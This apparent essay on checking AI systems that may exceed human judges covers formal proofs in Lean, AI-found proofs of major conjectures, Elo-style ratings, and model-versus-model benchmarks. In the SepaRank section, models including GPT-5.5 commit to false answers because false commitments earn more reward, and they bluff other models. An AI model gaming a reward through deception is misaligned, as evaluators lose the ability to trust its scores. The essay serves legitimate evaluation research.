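1. The checker sends the processor a mathematical function for each qubit. Every output of the function comes from exactly two inputs, one labelled 0 and the other labelled 1. The checker keeps a secret, the trapdoor, that lets it work out both inputs from the output. Without the trapdoor, finding both is infeasible.
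2. The processor applies the function to the qubit without measuring the qubit itself, measures only the output, and sends it to the checker. The qubit is now tied to one pair of inputs.
3. The checker chooses at random between a test and a measurement. In a test, the processor has to return one of the two inputs, and the checker confirms that it gives the right output. In a measurement, the processor performs the second kind of measurement and returns a string of bits, which the checker decodes with the trapdoor.

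To obtain a plain 0 or 1, the checker sends a different kind of function, in which each output comes from only one input, so the output already determines the result. The processor cannot distinguish the two kinds of function, so it cannot determine which measurement it is being used for. Mahadev proved that, unless it can break the cryptography, a processor that reliably passes the tests must be returning results that some real quantum state would produce.

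The cryptography relies on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors, which is to solve a large set of linear equations when each of them is slightly wrong. The school method of adding and subtracting equations works when they are exact, but here it makes the small errors accumulate until they swamp the answer. Nobody knows an efficient method, even for a quantum computer, but the cryptography has to assume that none exists, because this hasn't been proved. Freivalds's test doesn't depend on an assumption of this kind.

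The checker has little work to do, but the processor has to do far more than the original computation. It needs extra qubits to encode the steps of the computation, and for each of those qubits it has to evaluate a function with a key large enough to be secure. It must make very few errors and repeat the process many times, because a single wrong step changes the encoded state only slightly. Researchers have run small versions of related protocols on trapped-ion processors, but with keys that an ordinary computer could break. The protocol also provides evidence only to the checker, because anyone who knows the trapdoor could have faked the exchange, whereas anyone can check a pair of prime factors by multiplying them.

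### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematical proof is a certificate too, since following one is usually much easier than discovering it. But Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues point out in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* that the proofs mathematicians use differ from the logician's definition, in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Mathematicians leave out whatever they expect their readers to be able to fill in, and long proofs can contain mistakes that nobody notices.

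A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A user writes the theorem and its proof as code. Lean expands the code into elementary steps, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by one of a short list of rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the code.

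Anyone who relies on the result still has to trust the kernel, the computer that runs it and the axioms. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists some simpler ways to go wrong. Lean has a command, "sorry", that skips a proof, and users can add axioms of their own, including false ones. Another command lists every axiom a proof depends on, and the list should contain no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

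The hardest thing to check is what the theorem means. A user can write a complicated statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, even if it has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. Honest mistakes are also easy to make, because a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning in Lean, where subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The kernel checks the formula only as written, so whoever confirms its meaning has to know both Lean and the mathematics.

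### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians first relied on computers for parts of proofs that were too long to check by hand. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to nearly two thousand cases and checking them by computer. Many mathematicians were uneasy because no person could go through all the cases. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had written the whole proof in the proof assistant Coq, which checked both the cases and the argument connecting them.

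The Kepler conjecture is the claim that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the one grocers use to stack oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof that depended on very long computer calculations. After years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right but could not check all of the calculations. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014.

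Both checks confirmed results that most mathematicians already believed. Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics* lists the four-colour proof among several formal verifications of the 2000s and early 2010s that drew very little reaction from the profession. But in a later case, Peter Scholze, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, was not sure that one of his own proofs was correct. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he asked Buzzard whether it could be checked in Lean, and Lean confirmed it.

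In all of these cases, people had written the proof and understood its main ideas before anyone formalized it. This changed in 2026.

### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary proof.

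The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. They gave these grounds:

- Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
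- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The exported file was inert, so malicious code in the original could not have affected the checkers.

It is hard to think of a realistic way for all of this to be wrong. No referee could have become as confident in such a long proof by reading it, let alone in a day.

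The certificate did not give anyone an understanding of the proof. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medal winner, said that no human fully understands it yet, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a week Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and that the shorter version also passed its checks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing an account for human readers, which had reached 265 pages in its second version and was still incomplete.

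The checks do not measure how much of the achievement was Claude's, because the Lean code would be just as valid if Alpöge had written every line. Alpöge says he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. His account is good evidence that Claude did something he could not have done alone.

### When the code and the paper differ

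OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came with both a Lean proof and a paper. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of them is to determine whether the motion of an idealized fluid that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether the fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time.

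OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. The official problem allows such a force. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together, found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. A team of people had taken more than a decade to produce the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

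Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. On 11 September, the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review, according to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, then compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the arguments differ. One lemma in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the code needs *m* + 5, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the bounds for the same quantity differ between the paper and the code, as do the methods used to derive them.

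A model asked to translate a proof into Lean may correct an error in it, so someone who sees only that Lean accepted the translation might wrongly conclude that the original argument was right. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and this product equals −1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the model worked out the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and returned a valid Lean proof.

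This happens because a model usually revises the code until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not compare the code with the paper. If a step in the paper is wrong, the model can get the code accepted only by replacing that step.

Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof does not establish that OpenAI's paper is correct, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch is harmless for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in other work, because nobody has formally checked the lemma as the paper states it.

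They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a task harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This worst-case result doesn't show how often a careful translator would fail on an ordinary paper.

Comparing a formal statement with the original problem may require understanding a good deal of mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a consistent mathematical foundation. This is half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the roughly million-line Lean version matched the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They did not claim to understand the 1,147-page written proof, which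 OpenAI had not published.

A certificate is also of little use if part of it is missing. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release, so other mathematicians could not fully check the claim.

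### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it sorted into 372 groups of related results. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI acknowledged that the level of checking varied and that the proofs without formal versions might contain errors.

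According to Retraction Watch, as quoted in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after finding that a sign error invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 are about 2% of the total, but they reflect only the problems found almost immediately. Most of the manuscripts had not yet had a thorough independent review, so the other 98% should not be treated as confirmed.

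Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by OpenAI's outside advisory group, while International Business Times reports that the group had not endorsed them. Where the manuscripts have Lean proofs, those proofs are better evidence that the results are correct than either news report, provided someone has checked that the formal statements match the claimed results.

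One of the manuscripts' claims is a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, that the function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Alpöge's theorem has since shown that all the zeros in question have real part exactly 1/2, so the weaker claim must be true. The manuscript's own argument could still be wrong.

Human readers are still the best judges of whether a proof is interesting or new. OpenAI reports that when one of its models disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Nobody has enough mathematicians to check and explain 722 manuscripts at once in this way.

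### Open problems as tests

When answers are easy to check, an evaluator can test machines on questions that nobody can answer. The evaluator can choose unsolved problems and count how many the machine solves with a proof that Lean accepts. No answer key can leak into the training data because none exists, and the test cannot become too easy while unsolved problems remain.

But a problem that the evaluator thinks is open may already have been solved. In 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, and soon withdrew the claim. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that they had taken the word "open" from a website run by Thomas Bloom, who used it for problems he personally did not know a solution to. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Formal verification would not have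 revealed this, because a proof checker accepts a proof copied from an old paper just as it accepts a new one.

Partial borrowing is harder to detect. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presented ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with Lean proofs. Experts who studied the results told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. This may not make the theorems any less true, but it makes them weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself.

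Another difficulty is that companies choose which successes to publish. OpenAI said each of the ten results cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. For the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI did disclose that it had posed about 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems gives roughly 9%, but this is not a success rate, because a group may cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

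A fixed public list of problems helps with this. FrontierMath Erdős, from the research organization Epoch AI, has 68. Even then, the number a system solves within a fixed budget is very different from the number solved over all attempts. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of solving each of the 68 problems on each attempt. With one attempt at each, it will solve between three and four on average. With 20 independent attempts at each, it will solve about 44 (68 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 44). The fixed-budget figure is the one to use for comparing systems, for the same reason as with AlphaFold2's repeated runs in CASP16. The count over all attempts is a better guide to what people could eventually get from a system if they were willing to pay for more attempts.

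The difficulty of an open problem is also hard to judge. Generations of mathematicians have tried and failed to solve some open problems, while others have had little attention. Assessors can tell which were easy only after they are solved, and even then may misjudge the difficulty if the machine found a route that people would not have thought of.

First Proof, a test from early 2026, avoids part of this difficulty by using ten research problems that its authors had already solved. They know how hard the problems were for them, much as the laboratories that supply CASP's targets know the structures in advance. But a proof is harder to check when a machine writes it in ordinary prose. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI describes its attempts and notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*,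 by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, describes a system that writes its proofs from the start in a language such as Lean, which software can check, so an expert doesn't need to read every line.

### Answers without a short certificate

Most of what people want from capable machines cannot be checked in this way. If a machine proposes a drug molecule, chemists can confirm its formula and measure whether it attaches to the intended protein. But whether the drug cures people without harming them depends on how their bodies respond over months or years. Only clinical trials can show that, whatever evidence the machine supplies with its proposal.

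A business or military strategy is even harder to check, because its outcome depends on how other people respond. It may succeed when another strategy might have succeeded sooner, or fail despite being the best choice available.

Even in mathematics and games, some answers have no known short certificate. A 9,000-kilometre route through 50 cities proves that a route shorter than 10,000 kilometres exists. Proving that no route is shorter than 9,000 kilometres generally takes a much longer argument, because it has to cover all the other routes. A chess player can confirm a checkmate in three moves by going through the opponent's replies, but nobody knows a short way to confirm that a particular opening move is the best one.

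Formal proof works only for questions that someone can state formally. Programmers can prove that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order, but a program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement too. They also have to prove that the output contains the same items as the input. Those two requirements are enough for sorting, but nobody has a complete set of requirements for "this program is safe to give to the public". A proof that a program meets an incomplete set could make people trust it more than they should.

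A machine's record on problems with certificates is a risky basis for judging its advice. Developers can train a model on enormous numbers of these problems because a computer can mark every attempt, but they have no equally easy way to mark a strategy. A model could therefore become far better at proofs than at planning. Debate, in which two systems argue before a weaker judge, is one proposal for checking long arguments that have no certificate, but the judge must be able to settle at least the last disputed step.

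## Rating machines against one another

It is easy to see who won a chess game, so evaluators don't need an answer key to rank programs that play far better than they do. Researchers have recently tried to rank language models without an answer key too, by having the models write questions for one another and criticize one another's answers.

### From pairwise comparisons to Elo ratings

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment, a way to turn comparisons into a scale. When people lift two weights and say which feels heavier, they nearly always agree if one is twice as heavy as the other, but often disagree if the two are almost equal. Thurstone used the share of people who put one thing above another to estimate how far apart the two are. Nobody has to name a weight in grams, so the method also works for things without a natural unit,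 such as how serious different crimes seem.

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, applied a similar idea to chess players, and the United States Chess Federation adopted his system in 1960. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If A is rated 400 points above B, A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10⁻¹) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games, that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Elo's own version used the normal curve instead, which gives similar values.

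After each game, player A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is A's actual score, E is A's expected score, and K sets how much the rating can change. With K = 32, a player gains about 3 points for beating someone rated 400 points lower and drops about 29 for losing to them.

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, predicts results in the same way but estimates all the ratings at once, choosing those that make the recorded results most probable. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks language models by doctors' preferences, uses both methods and notes that Bradley–Terry works better when some pairs have rarely or never been compared. Bradley–Terry also ignores the order of the games, which suits fixed programs because, unlike people, they do not improve between games.

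### Ratings beyond the best human

If the best human player has a rating of 2,800 and scores 0.09 against engine A, engine A's rating is about 3,200. If engine B scores 0.91 against engine A, its rating is about 3,600. Without any games between the human and engine B, the formula predicts that the human would score 1 / (1 + 10²) against it, or about one draw in 50 games. Engine C can then extend the scale by playing engine B, and later engines can extend it in the same way.

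The intermediate engines are necessary because a player who wins every game has no finite rating in the Bradley–Terry model. A larger assumed rating gap always makes those results more probable. But each link in the chain adds error. If the estimated gap between each engine and the next has a standard error of 20 points, and the errors are independent, the estimated gap across nine links has a standard error of 60 points.

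The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. Somebody therefore has to choose the zero point, and *The Token Games* (2026), a contest in which language models set one another puzzles, does so by setting the rating of the alphabetically first model at 1,000.

Ratings from separate pools of players are not comparable. In April 2018 the World Chess Federation rated the American player Tatev Abrahamyan 2366, while the US Chess Federation rated her 2473. Engines mostly play other engines, so a claim that an engine is 800 points above the world champion depends on a few games against people and a long chain of games between engines.

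The size of a rating point depends on the contest. If A beats B in 60% of single games, with no draws, the gap between them is about 70 points. If they play best-of-three matches instead, A wins 64.8% of them and the gap is about 106 points, although neither player has changed. A gap of 400 points in chess and one of 400 points in a mathematics contest therefore do not represent equal differences in skill.

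### Cycles

A rating also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This need not be true. Take three dice, each with three numbers that are equally likely to come up:

- A has 2, 4 and 9.
- B has 1, 6 and 8.
- C has 3, 5 and 7.

Of three dice, A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) explains the general point with sticks. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third, but "longer more often than" does not have to work that way. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three dice the same rating and wrongly predict even chances for every pair.

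Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles like this are most common among players of medium strength and rare among the very weak and the very strong. They prove this for a broad class of games and test it on nine real ones. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in games from two online chess servers. So did *JiangJun* (2023) in over 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were most common among players who won between 40% and 60% of the time.

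Some apparent cycles are noise from too few games. *Game Arena* (2026) analysed 31,472 games of Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, between language models. The full set contained no cycles, but cycles appeared in smaller samples of it.

This makes ratings of the strongest programs somewhat more trustworthy, if those programs are near the top of what is possible in their game. The strongest program so far may not be, and much weaker opponents have beaten top-rated Go programs. When cycles matter, evaluators can give each player two numbers instead of one, as in a method that *Inclusion Arena* (2025) describes, or publish the results for every pair. Neither option gives a simple ranking, because players that form a cycle, like the three dice, have no correct ranking.

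### Contests in which the machines set the questions

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 language models by having them set math problems for one another. Each model wrote 30 problems, and all of the others tried to solve them. The ratings came from a statistical model like Bradley–Terry, which treats every attempt as a game between a solver and a problem. The Italian mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior held a similar contest in 1535, with 30 problems each, and Tartaglia won by solving all of Fior's problems while Fior solved none of his.

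OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest rating for solving problems, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems and came first overall, because the two roles counted equally. Writing hard problems was difficult. About 39% of the valid problems were so easy that every model that tried them found the right answer, so they did not help to distinguish the solvers.

The rules of chess settle who won a game, but someone has to decide whether a solution to a problem is correct. Xu and colleagues asked for answers as single mathematical expressions, which a program could compare with the problem author's answer. If any solver disagreed with the author, GPT-5.4, which was also a contestant, decided whether the problem was valid and which answer was right. This may be tolerable when a person could check the decisions, but the contests are meant for questions that people can't answer.

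### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

Marro and colleagues designed Critique-Resilient Benchmarking for what they call the post-comprehension regime, in which people can no longer do all the usual work of writing and marking a test. An answer counts as correct if no critic can demonstrate a specific error in it within a set amount of effort.

1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model may object that the question is ambiguous or impossible, or that the author's answer is wrong. If the judges uphold even one objection, the organizers discard the question.
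3. Another model answers the question. If it fails to produce an answer, the author wins.
4. The author either accepts this answer, in which case the answerer wins, or alleges a specific fault. The fault may be an error, such as a step that does not follow, or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
5. The two models can argue about the allegation for up to five turns each, and then the remaining models vote. A unanimous verdict stands. Otherwise a person rules on the alleged fault, without having to judge the rest of the answer.

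A version of the Bradley–Terry model then turns the results into ratings. The probability that the answerer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ)))

where β is the answerer's strength, α is the author's, and δ is how much harder the question is than that author's average. The author's strength combines two skills, writing hard questions and finding errors in answers. Marro and colleagues could not separate them, because when an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the author may have missed a mistake.

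A test of the method on mathematics used eight models, ranging from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to its much stronger GPT-5.2. Each model had to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. With the other seven models answering each question, there were 2,464 possible answers, about 77% of which involved questions that survived the objections. GPT-3.5 wrote a valid question in only 8 of the 44 areas, even with five attempts at each, while the four strongest models wrote one in every area.

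Human judges ruled on only 44 disputes about answers. Including disputes about questions and some preliminary runs, they ruled on 186 claims, which took about 90 person-hours. The judges all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and they could use any tool, including language models.

### How well the ratings matched other tests

The answerers' ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics contests written by people, where 1 would mean the same order. These correlations confirm that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but they are little evidence of whether it ranks the strong ones correctly, because the eight models fell into two very different groups. On AIME, one of the three contests, the four strong models scored between 89% and 96% and the four weak ones between 6% and 20%. A method that put the strong group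 above the weak one and then ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76.

In a more direct test of the ratings, Marro and colleagues calculated them from some of the questions and used them to predict which machine would win on the rest. The predictions were right 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common result. The ratings therefore measure something stable, though that could be a consistent bias among the judges.

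Marro and colleagues also tested whether judges could be much weaker than the models they judge. They had each of the eight models rule on the disputes that people had decided, and even GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with the people. The ranking of answerers hardly changed when models replaced people, but people had the final say on too few answers for it to change much. Agreement is also easy when most allegations are true. The panels of models upheld 566 of the roughly 620 allegations against answers, so a judge that upheld every allegation without reading it would have matched them more than 90% of the time.

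### Surviving today's critics

A critic can show that a proof has an error by finding a wrong step, but a proof that survives criticism may still have an error that every critic missed. Marro and colleagues acknowledge this and describe correctness in their system as relative to the critics, the judges and the effort allowed. They see this as an advantage because evaluators can rerun old questions with stronger critics and update the ratings. But an answer can then count as correct one year and incorrect the next, and nobody can tell from a rating how many errors the critics missed.

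To estimate how often errors went undetected, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a stronger model that was not in the contest, look for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that could not both be right. It found 160 incompatible pairs among 3,779, or 4.2%. The rate was 15 to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. They take this as a sign that fewer errors survive as models improve. They may be right, but two models that make the same mistake give compatible answers, and strong models trained on similar data could well share mistakes.

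People would also be unlikely to see a mistake that the judges shared. They saw an allegation only when the judges disagreed, and nobody made an allegation about the 1,201 answers that the authors accepted. The method saves human effort by relying on disagreement between models, so it is weakest where the models agree and are wrong.

The questions in this trial were also too easy to show how the method works beyond human understanding. GPT-5.4 judged 97 to 99% of the four strongest models' answers to be correct. One question was to find the singular points of a curve, which a mathematician could do. The trial shows that the procedure can be carried out, and that people can settle narrow disputes about mathematics they could have worked out themselves with enough time.

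### SepaRank

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating models without judges. It argues that above human ability, test writers may not know which tasks are both hard and possible to verify. In its protocol, SepaRank, models earn points for questions that separate the other models from one another.

1. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer, which it keeps hidden.
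2. Each of the other models, the solvers, states a probability that the committed answer is "yes".
3. The proposer earns more the more these probabilities differ, measured for example by their variance.
4. Each solver loses the square of the difference between its probability and the committed answer, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. A solver that always gives 50% loses 0.25 each time.

If five solvers give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.128. If they all give 0.5, the variance is zero and the proposer earns nothing. This rule is meant to stop proposers from asking about things only they know. For example, intelligence doesn't help a solver decide whether the proposer is thinking of an even number, so sensible solvers will all give 0.5.

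Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five companies in ten games of 20 rounds, with five solvers for each question. In one version, the proposers wrote short computer programs and the question was whether the program would output 1. In the other, they wrote questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 came first and second in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last.

The scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' average on existing benchmarks, 0.91 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 0.70 with AIME, and 0.61 with GSM-Symbolic, a test of school arithmetic. The runs were small, to save money, and most used the models' lowest reasoning settings. Many models with similar scores were statistically indistinguishable, especially in the version with ordinary language, and Han and colleagues call the results preliminary.

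### When false answers pay

A proposer in SepaRank can commit to a false answer. In the version with programs, 87% of commitments matched what the program returned. False commitments earned the proposer 2.4 times as much reward as true ones, possibly because some solvers worked out what the program would do while others treated the question as a trick and gave the opposite answer, so their probabilities were far apart.

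GPT-5.5 had the best score and was the least honest proposer. It alternated between true and false commitments on the same type of question. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked lower than expected in this version. It was honest 97.5% of the time, and 92% of its programs contained comments, which made them easier to solve. Its low score as a proposer may therefore reflect a habit of being helpful more than a lack of ability.

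False commitments also mean that solvers have to predict the proposer's committed answer instead of the truth. In an extra run in which solvers could see who had written each question, one proposer asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". A solver that remembered this later gave 50% on another of that proposer's questions to limit its possible loss. In the same run, GPT-5.5 worked out a proposer's hidden answer from its previous commitments. Han and colleagues regard understanding other agents as part of intelligence, so they may accept this. But someone measuring a model's ability in mathematics or chemistry would not want the score to depend on how well it bluffs.

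For programs, the organizers can easily fix this problem by running each one and rejecting any false commitment. For questions in ordinary language, they would need somebody to decide the true answer, and SepaRank is supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Private information that looks like difficulty

The defence against secret questions works only if the solvers are well calibrated, and the weaker ones were not. GPT-4o mini was confident even though 40% of its answers were on the wrong side of 50%, and its average loss was 0.388, worse than if it had always answered 50%. Suppose four solvers answer 0.5 to a question about a secret and an overconfident one answers 0.95. The variance is about 0.03, so the proposer earns some reward for a question that tests no knowledge, although the question does expose the overconfident solver. Han and colleagues suggest choosing stronger solvers more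 often as a game goes on, mainly to stop proposers from earning easy rewards by separating strong models from weak ones, but this should also reduce the reward for secret questions.

A proposer can also enlarge small differences between solvers by joining many questions into one. If one solver is 99% sure of each of 20 independent statements and another is 90% sure, they should put the probability that all 20 are true at about 0.82 and 0.12, respectively. Han and colleagues did not see any model do this, and they think it might be a fair way to make a question harder.

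Critique-Resilient Benchmarking is more vulnerable to a different kind of secret, an answer that a model knows only because it built the question from it. A model can multiply two large primes and ask the others to factor the product. The answer is correct and easy to check, so any objection to the question fails. The other models then fail to factor the number, and the model that wrote the question gets credit for a hard problem that took almost no skill to write. Since all the answerers fail alike, the question hardly affects their ranking, but it inflates the question writer's rating. Marro and colleagues advise against treating that rating as a measure of ability outside the contest. The same trick could do more harm in *MathDuels*, where writing problems counts for half of the final score.

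*Environment Duels* (2026), another contest of this kind, has models attempt each task with and without a hint from its author. If good solvers fail a task without the hint but pass with it, the task is at least possible. After the task authors had seen how solvers did in the first round, the pass rate without hints fell from 84.9% to 78.5%, and the improvement from hints rose from 6.3 to 13.4 percentage points. But a hint can contain an insight that a better solver would have had, or a fact that nobody could have guessed, such as one of the two prime factors of a large number that the task asks solvers to factor. Someone has to read the hints to tell these cases apart.

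### What the ratings mean above the human range

Both new methods have been compared only with tests that people wrote and could mark. A high correlation with those tests is evidence that a method works in the range they cover. It is weaker evidence that the method works for the systems it is meant to rate, which get everything on the tests right, because the tests can no longer reveal errors in the ratings.

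Evaluators could better test these ratings in a subject where they know the answers and the models do not. For example, they could have models argue about chess endgames without access to tablebases, then check whether the ratings match the models' real error rates. If the ratings were accurate even for positions that none of the models could solve, evaluators would have more reason to trust them where no tablebase exists.

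Such a comparison would also help anchor the ratings, which otherwise show only how models compare with one another. Even if every model in a contest is wrong most of the time, one still comes first, possibly by hundreds of rating points. A hospital choosing between two systems that predict drug doses could learn from a contest which is better, but not whether either is safe to use. In chess, the tests against tablebases gave the ratings of two Leela networks an absolute meaning by showing how often each network made a mistake in four-piece endings. No one can yet attach error rates like these to a language model's rating on questions that people cannot answer.

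## Looking for errors without an answer key

Evaluators can sometimes prove that a system has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. If two clocks in a room show different times, at least one must be wrong. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking used the same reasoning to search for incompatible pairs of answers.

A consistency check tests whether several answers can all be true together. Programmers have long used such checks, called metamorphic testing, on software whose output they can't easily predict. A programmer who doesn't know the sine of 40 degrees can still check that a program gives the same value for 40 and 140 degrees, because their sines are equal.

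### Equivalent positions in chess

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea in a general form. The evaluator needs a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, both of which people can check. Whenever the questions stand in relation P, their true answers must stand in relation Q. A system *f* is consistent if its own answers do the same:

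P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Suppose a system estimates how likely a team is to win a knockout tournament and how likely it is to reach the final. No team can win without reaching the final, so the second probability must be at least as high as the first. If the system gives 30% for winning and 20% for reaching the final, at least one of those numbers is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

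The rules of chess provide several relations of this kind. These relations apply to positions with any number of pieces, whereas tablebases cover only positions with up to seven. Fluri and colleagues used four of the relations to test Leela Chess Zero, which rates each position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win).

- If the two sides swap their pieces and the board is otherwise equivalent, the player to move should have the same rating.
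- If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.
- If a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it.
- The rating should hardly change after the move that Leela itself recommends.

Fluri and colleagues tested rotations and reflections on 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns, and each of the other checks on 400,000 positions from a database of real games. Leela searched 400 nodes for each rating, which is enough for superhuman play. The table gives the share of positions in which two ratings that should have matched differed by more than each threshold.

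| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A gap of 0.5 is the difference between an even position and one in which a player can expect to score 75%. Leela had larger gaps in about 180 of the 200,000 random positions. Its higher failure rate on these positions doesn't necessarily mean that it handles rotation worse than swapped sides. Random positions without pawns are unlike those in ordinary games, and Fluri and colleagues took the largest gap among several versions of each board.

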